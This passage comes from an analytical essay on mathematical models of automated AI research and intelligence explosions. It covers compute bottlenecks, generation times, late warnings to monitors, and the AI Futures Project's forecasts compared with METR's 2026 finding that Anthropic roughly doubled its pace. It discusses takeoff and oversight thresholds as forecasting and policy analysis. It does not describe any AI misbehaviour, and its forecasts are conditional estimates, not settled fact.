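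Researchers can estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β, from steady growth. The date of the singularity depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a perfect measurement of r would not give a date. With r fixed at 1.39, the singularity is 34 months away if β is 0.5, 17 months away if β is 1.01 and 8 months away if β is 2. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods when effort sped up or slowed down and progress responded, and they have to guess how long the response took.

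The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd, because Jones's theory sets λ at 1 or less on the grounds that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That could be true of AI research, but computing power and ideas from outside may also have grown along with the number of researchers, in which case the estimate includes the effects of all three, not just of adding researchers.

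If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the singularity disappears. Holding β fixed is a little unfair, though, because with λ = 1 the same historical data would imply a lower β. Keeping r at 1.39 instead gives a β of 0.72 and a singularity after 23 months. The data don't show which correction is right.

Chan and colleagues cite one estimate of r with a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09. With β at 1.01, the singularity is six months away if r is at the top of that range and never happens if r is at the bottom. As an illustration, Li and colleagues turned the range into a probability distribution, which gave a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to the singularity was 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten.

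The average wait in those cases is infinite, even though each has a singularity at a finite date, because values of r just above 1 put the date so far away that they dominate the average. A mean date from an equation like this therefore has little meaning, and forecasters should instead give a median and the chance of no singularity.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The core equation assumes that a fixed stock of chips can keep supporting faster research as long as the software improves. But AI research requires experiments, and large ones need a lot of computing power, so running a million AI researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for the same chips.

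Economists often describe two inputs like these with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and F is their combined contribution. If ρ is above zero, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power without limit. If ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other, and with K fixed at 1, F stays below 2^(−1/ρ) however large L becomes.

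| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses the second row as an example, with a limit of about 30 times today's pace. The table assumes equal weights and a pace proportional to F. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.5 lowers the limit from about 30 times today's pace to four times. The historical record offers little evidence about either case, because nobody has yet had anything close to unlimited research labour.

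Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this relationship from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed with their relative cost. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when the inputs can replace each other and below 1 when they can't.

The first version counts all the computing power a company uses for research and gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that computing power is not a bottleneck. The second version divides that computing power by the size of the company's most advanced models, because some ideas can only be tested at full scale. If a company's research computing and its largest models both grow a hundredfold, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. This version gives an elasticity of about zero, which means that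 extra researchers are nearly useless without more computing power.

The two versions cover the same companies and years but lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible, because they differ on what counts as an experiment. The first version is closer to the truth if researchers can test most ideas on small models and trust the results at large scale, and the second is closer if many improvements only show up at full scale. The dispute over World3 was similar.

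Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Allowing for computing power could cut the estimated returns to research to roughly a third, which would take a central estimate of 1.39 for r well below the threshold. They argue that more historical data of the same kind won't settle the question and that somebody should run experiments. For example, a company could give comparable teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress, or test how often improvements found on small models survive at larger scale. These experiments would be expensive, but cheap compared with training a leading model.

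### Larger simulations

The core equation covers only software. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) put the loop inside a model of the whole economy. The model's main stocks are software, the quality of chip designs, the number of chips and ordinary capital. In the model, AI takes over more tasks as it improves, including some in software and hardware research, and investors respond by spending more on AI.

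Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years. The length of takeoff depends mainly on how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20 per cent of them. If it needs 10,000 times more, takeoff lasts four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year and 2.7 years when it grows thirtyfold.

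The framework models the feedback loops in detail, but Davidson had to choose the size of that gap by judgement because no measurement determines it. The framework also treats effective compute as the main limit on what AI can do, so its dates would be too early if suitable training data ran short or if some skill didn't improve with scale.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) emphasizes the economic loop more. AI automates tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE's stocks are similar to Davidson's, but it calculates the investment that would be best for society instead of assuming how investors behave. Key parameters include how much computing full automation requires, how easily automated tasks can replace the rest, and how costly it is to expand investment quickly.

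With its standard settings, GATE puts the optimal level of AI spending in 2025 far above what companies spent. The world may have been investing much too little, but GATE also assumes that investors know in advance that automation will be profitable, which real investors don't. Its early growth rates are therefore better read as showing what a well-informed planner would do than as a forecast.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for linked loops of this kind. Research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector could overcome them alone.

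For example, suppose that the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to A^(−0.1)·H^(0.3), where A is software quality and H is hardware quality, and that the growth rate of hardware is proportional to H^(−0.1)·A^(0.3). If hardware quality stays constant, software growth gradually slows. If both improve together, so that A and H stay equal, each growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, and both A and H reach infinity in finite time. Someone who studied only software would measure its diminishing returns correctly but wrongly conclude that growth would slow.

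In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the result depends heavily on that condition. Linked feedback loops make an explosion possible with a lower r for software alone, but they add exponents to estimate. Chip factories and power stations also take much longer to build than software takes to copy.

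### The time each round takes

A differential equation treats feedback as instant, but in practice a company has an idea, tests it, trains a new model and puts that model to work on the next idea. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it. Rewriting the software tools around an existing model takes seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades.

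Ord shows that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, but doesn't require the improvements to grow. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any period. Each one makes a finite improvement, so there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become.

A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how much a minimum doubling time matters. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, reaching a singularity, or infinite speed, after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After four years, computers are then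 32 times as fast as at the start and are doubling in speed every three months.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for the core equation. If new software takes a fixed time to reach the AI researchers, any delay at all removes the singularity. But growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, software that is 100 times better than today's becomes 10,000 times better in 6.4 months, and 100 million times better in another 6.4. (The proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay. If some of it is immediate, the result may not hold.)

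Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential until research runs at machine speed and generations can't get any shorter. Growth then becomes exponential at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off. This seems more plausible than a singularity, but when the fast phase begins and how fast it gets still depend on parameters that nobody knows well.

### What measurements can show

Ord's second result is that whether an equation has a singularity depends on how growth responds to software quality at every level, including levels far above today's. Measurements cover only a small range of levels, and growth may respond more than proportionately within that range and less so above it, or the reverse. An observed r above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

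Rising growth rates aren't enough to produce a singularity either. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continues, the measure is still finite at every date. The standard equation can't represent this case, because in that equation all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

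The choice of measure can also change the apparent pattern. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Some measures could even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If AI systems went from nearly reliable to fully reliable on a certain kind of task, the average time between their mistakes would become infinite.

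The best recent evidence concerns how much AI has already sped up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads the METR report as showing that it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

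A doubling of the pace is a large effect, and it shows that the first half of the loop is real, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. Handing more of the research to AI raises effort, which speeds up progress for a while whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the speed-up fades once there is nothing left to hand over, because ideas get harder to find faster than better software can compensate. Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends mostly on whether the speed-up compounds. OpenAI's internal figures don't show that r is above 1 either. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI recorded 3.1 days of AI agents' running time for every human working day, but Li and colleagues point out that this measures activity, not effective research effort.

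### Lumpy progress and late warnings

Li and colleagues also modeled progress that arrives in separate steps at random times. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the next one tends to come sooner when the software is better. They used λ − β = 0.39 and the same starting growth rate throughout. Times in the table are in months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average time to singularity | 90 per cent range | Average wait before acceleration is detectable | Average time left |
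|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date is quite predictable when progress consists of hundreds of small steps, because good and bad luck average out, but it is less predictable when progress consists of a few large ones. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the 90 per cent range runs from under ten months to nearly three years, even when the forecaster knows every parameter exactly.

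The last two columns describe a test that distinguishes steady from accelerating progress and is wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time. With small steps, a monitor can detect acceleration while most of the time remains. With doublings, detection takes nine improvements and leaves under two months on average. With tenfold jumps, it leaves about a week.

These are close to best-case results. The monitor sees every improvement when it happens and knows both the original rate and exactly how fast any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, though they haven't proved it, that a monitor who doesn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. Actual observers see published papers and finished products, often months late.

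Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. AI progress includes thousands of small adjustments and an occasional large advance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an "idea" has no direct counterpart in the data. They prove that the date is less predictable when ideas vary in size than when they are equal, even if the average date is the same. The top row is therefore probably too optimistic about both the date and the warning, unless the large advances turn out to consist of many small ones.

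### Thresholds and a limited range

Modellers in this field don't take the infinity literally. Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where the model breaks down, and note that physical limits must eventually bring r below 1. Ord argues that a model can be useful over a limited range, and in this case capability could increase enormously within a short period.

We can quantify that defence using λ − β = 0.39, which makes the pace of progress proportional to A^0.39. If the equation holds only until software is ten times better, which takes ten months, progress will by then be about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. If it holds until software is 100 times better, which takes 14 months, progress will be six times as fast. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe requires the exponents to stay the same through nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement with no additional chips.

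This is a much better use of the equation than quoting the date when it reaches infinity, because the reader can see how far the assumption has to be extrapolated. But von Foerster's population curve failed some fifty years before its singularity, and the AI equation could fail just as early if computing power is a bottleneck or if the last few tasks in AI research prove hard to automate.

The other defence is that such models locate thresholds, which can help people compare policies even when the dates are unreliable. Suppose a company diverts half of its AI researchers to safety work and keeps the share constant. With λ at 1.40, Li and colleagues' formula multiplies the time to the singularity by 2.6, from about 17 months to 44, but doesn't remove it. Removing it takes a share that keeps rising, to 47 per cent when software is ten times better than today's and 85 per cent when it is a thousand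 times better. Growth is then exponential. (Slower growth doesn't guarantee safety, as Li and colleagues stress, because safety research might still fall behind.)

Those percentages depend on the same uncertain λ and β, but the difference between a constant share and a rising one does not, provided r is above 1 and the equation holds. As with isolation during the Ebola epidemic, the kind of action required may be clearer than the timing. But health officials could re-estimate the reproduction number every few weeks from new cases, while the available estimates of r come from research done by humans and have to be applied to research that AI systems do almost alone.

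Ord suggests that regulators require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Companies could start reporting these times now. The reports would show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter, though they would not reveal r.

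## The AI Futures Project's forecasts against events

Most equations for automated AI research come without dated forecasts that can be checked. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is an exception. It has published dates, probabilities and parameter values since April 2025 and has publicly revised them several times. AI has not yet reached any of the group's main milestones, so nobody can score those dates. But the group also predicted what would happen along the way, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

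### The models behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved back to 2028. Other members' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year. They suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th percentile for speed.

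The AI Futures Project used two models to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of coding task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. For the other, the project estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added guesses of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work.

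A separate takeoff model covered progress after the superhuman coder. The team used their judgement to estimate how long each step would take if humans did all the research and how much AI would speed it up, then divided the time by the speed-up. For example, they thought humans would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They assumed AI would make research 5 times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast by the end, which cuts the four years to about five months.

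In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticised a version of the time-horizon model in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time by construction. As titotal showed, the forecast therefore depends very little on how capable AI is today.

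To see why, suppose the first doubling takes five months and a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 256 hours, about six weeks of full-time work.

| Time horizon today | Doublings needed | Months, if doubling time is constant | Months, if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.9 seconds | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 30 | 150 | 48 |
| 0.8 nanoseconds | 50 | 250 | 50 |

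In the last column, an AI limited to tasks shorter than a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder only 17 months later than one that can already do 15-minute tasks. The answer depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the assumed 10 per cent, so the data on current AI hardly affect it.

titotal also ran the accelerating curve backwards and found that it fitted METR's historical data poorly. Von Foerster's population curve at least matched the past before it failed.

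The Project acknowledged and corrected some of the errors that titotal had found in its work, but it defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can do everything a person can do has no task length at which it fails and people succeed, so its time horizon, measured against people, must become infinite at some date. A plain exponential never does. This is a good argument for expecting the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last.

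### A model with 33 parameters and one with eight

The Project replaced these models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates progress in three stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the coding, so researchers can run experiments sooner. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

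In the next stage, AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. In the final stage, AI systems do the research that improves their successors' taste. Progress then keeps accelerating if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition that plays much the same role as r in the research feedback equation.

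The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier one. The Project attributed the change mostly to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

The added detail did not solve the problem titotal raised. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note of February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, so it plays the same role as the disputed 10 per cent. Kwa doubted that anyone could determine its value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

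Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its core is this equation:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, each person has twice as much time for the rest, and when it can do 99 per cent, each has a hundred times as much. The share f follows a logistic curve as effective compute, C·S, grows, but it never reaches 1, so people remain a bottleneck.

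The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is several hundred to several thousand times today's, even though Kwa left out full automation and superhuman research taste.

Two parameters, β and how much AI has to improve to automate more of the work, affect the date much more than the others. Over Kwa's range for the second parameter, moving from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold rise in effective compute. He assumes that in early 2026 effective compute grows 5-fold a year from software and 2.6-fold from chips, or 13-fold combined. At that rate, the rise would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

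Kwa's smaller model reaches a broadly similar conclusion with a quarter of the parameters, and a reader can see which of them matter. That is a point in its favour, but the agreement doesn't confirm either model, because Kwa based his on the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around. He wanted to test it on data from before 2026, but AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it against. He also concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. That seems too strong, since the models he tried were variations on one design.

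### Four sets of dates in a year

The table gives median dates. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each set their own parameters for the model and then adjusted its results, so the dates depend on their judgement as well as the model.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
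| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In eight months, Kokotajlo's expected wait for the Automated Coder fell from about four years to 15 months. Both forecasters had lengthened their timelines when the December model came out.

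Some of the April revision came from new data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's revised measurements and newly tested models suggested that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Reaching one year takes 1.6 fewer doublings than reaching three, or about six months less at his new rate, so this judgement accounts for perhaps a third of the revision of roughly a year and a half.

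By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had decided that the time horizon was a poor guide. They concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

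All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. Kokotajlo stressed that he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. But the same person had made all the guesses, and the group admitted that a wish to confirm existing views might have influenced them. Lifland had looked at the output of a simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

The medians also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. The upper ends were about 40 years apart, although both forecasters used the same equations and mostly the same evidence.

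The AI Futures Project clarified in August that all its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some of its forecasters had made that assumption, while its documentation had implied the opposite. The dates are therefore conditional, and if companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, a missed date won't be clear evidence against the model.

### The August calculation

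Lifland and colleagues also published a much simpler version of the uplift method, which anyone can check. It needs only three numbers:

- the coding uplift today, which Kokotajlo put at 2x
- the time it takes for the excess over 1 to double, which he put at 5 months
- the uplift at which coding counts as automated, which he put at 20x

An uplift of 2x exceeds the 1x baseline by 1, and an uplift of 20x exceeds it by 19. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months from mid-August 2026, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027, and 7 months gives February 2029.

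The starting value matters just as much, because the model extrapolates the uplift's excess over 1x. That excess is only a fifth as large for an uplift of 1.2x as for one of 2x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

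All of these starting values have some support. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. The target matters less, since raising it to 32x, the full model's median, delays the central date by less than four months.

The doubling time is even harder to measure. Anthropic's surveys had reported 1.25x seven months before the 4x figure, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model that staff were using in April was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

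Surveys like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey on model use showed little about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it, which looks like an important criticism in hindsight.

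### Grading the scenario

The Project also compared *AI 2027* with events by estimating, for each quantitative prediction, how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's in February 2026 and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. By August the estimate ranged from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which predictions they included and how they averaged them.

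That is a good result for a detailed scenario written in early 2025. Most published scenarios are never graded, but its own authors graded this one and reported what they got wrong. They had expected the public to pay far more attention to AI by then. They had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

The February figure, however, is an average drawn largely from benchmark scores, data-centre construction and similar measures, many of which would have risen without any feedback loop. The most important measure is AI software R&D uplift, which drives the takeoff in the scenario. On that measure, the Project itself estimated that reality was only 17 per cent of the prediction. It later explained that the comparison looked worse because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

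World3's record up to 2000 had the same weakness, since the loops behind its collapse had barely begun to act.

### METR goes inside Anthropic

The most important number changed abruptly in November 2026, when METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

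Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached this conclusion. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. Their main public measurement was an index of capability that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

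That range covers only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

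Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a modeller would most want. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

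The Project interpreted METR's figures as showing a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4 per cent, though the distribution was less than three months old. They estimated that AI was already accelerating progress as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

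The size of the surprise depends heavily on METR's central estimates. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, which fits the Project's figure. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part if it caused 50 per cent | AI's part if it caused 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
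| 1.4x | 1.18x | 1.31x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

If the figure for all developers is closer to the truth, AI was speeding up progress by at most about 1.3x, and the forecast doesn't look nearly so bad.

### How much to believe the estimate

Other evidence from Anthropic supports a figure near 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, although it thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had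 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

When the Project published its August forecasts, Anthropic already privately believed that it was close to a doubling. The model's failed forecast may therefore have been wrong mainly about how much AI was contributing at the start, and less wrong about how quickly that contribution would grow. Von Foerster, by contrast, knew the population fairly well but was wrong about its growth.

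On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

There are also reasons for doubt. The capability index covers well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several capability measures had clearly accelerated, but the acceleration seemed to begin with the first reasoning models in 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. A new training method can evidently speed up progress for a while without much help from AI. Epoch AI also warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

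The technology writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal tasks as contrary evidence. The data are useful because they come from other companies and from work closer to real research than most benchmarks. If neither company shows a similar acceleration, Anthropic's doubling may be temporary or limited to Anthropic, which would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. But success on a set of tasks measures a model's capability, and researchers can get much faster with a model that still fails many tasks outright. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So Naam's evidence counts more against an early date for full automation than against the present speed-up.

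Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute, and compute did not speed up, so software must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally to software progress, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings her estimate of the effect on researchers to around 10x.

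Staff at Anthropic report about 12x, which is close, but METR had found this kind of evidence weak. The August three-parameter model gives an uplift of only 2.5x for November. That figure covers coding alone, and most people would expect coding to have sped up more than research as a whole, so the gap is, if anything, larger than it looks.

### Re-running a model that had just failed

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues tried several simple methods alongside their full model. They kept the full model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. The table shows each method's forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

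| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November | February 2027 |

The group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

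These five methods rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic, and much of that data comes from its staff, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's recent pace reflects a single improvement in training, most of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

Filtering is correct if the equations are right and only the parameters are uncertain. But when something appears to happen that a model gave a probability of less than 4 per cent, there is a fair chance that the equations are wrong, and filtering can't fix them. Filtering also bases the new forecast on a small group of extreme simulations. The Project chose its parameter ranges with typical futures in mind, and probably gave much less thought to how parameters would combine in the fastest few per cent of simulations.

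The results also depend on what the filter includes. When Lifland and colleagues also required simulations to match an estimated AI contribution of 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most of the simulations that had passed the first filter.

Nebel and colleagues also kept the old equations when they recalibrated World3. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project did consider changes to their model's equations as well as its parameters, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

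The simple extrapolations are probably safer than the filtered model for forecasting the next year. They leave out the feedback from automation, so their dates would be too late if that feedback is strengthening. Their dates could also be too early, because they assume the recent fast trend will last and it may have been a temporary burst. The full model includes the feedback, but how strong the feedback is at higher levels of automation is still a matter of judgement.

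### Forecasts made by judgement

Forecasters who did not use a detailed model were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The Project's model therefore did no worse than some well-informed people on this question. The Project also published a probability, which makes the model's error much easier to measure.

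Staff at AI companies seem to have come closer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that some company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than they did, and gave those claims a little weight. Mowshowitz thinks that outsiders should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI months earlier. That is easier to say in hindsight, because companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast, and other researchers there expected it to take longer. Still, company staff could see internal models and data that outside forecasters couldn't, and this access was more useful for judging the present pace than a better equation would have been.

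Surveys of wider groups have a mixed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecasts were fairly close on benchmark scores but far too low on AI companies' revenue. Longer-range forecasts are much less stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the year by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. The Project's dates have moved much less, although an 18-month revision matters much more when the event is only two years away.

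Judgement has sometimes improved on the Project's own models. The older timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 because the model might contain errors he didn't know about. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate. In August, Halstead lowered the new model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent for similar reasons. Both adjustments made the forecasts slower or less confident, but the evidence three months after Halstead's favoured earlier dates. An allowance for unknown errors should probably widen a forecast in both directions.

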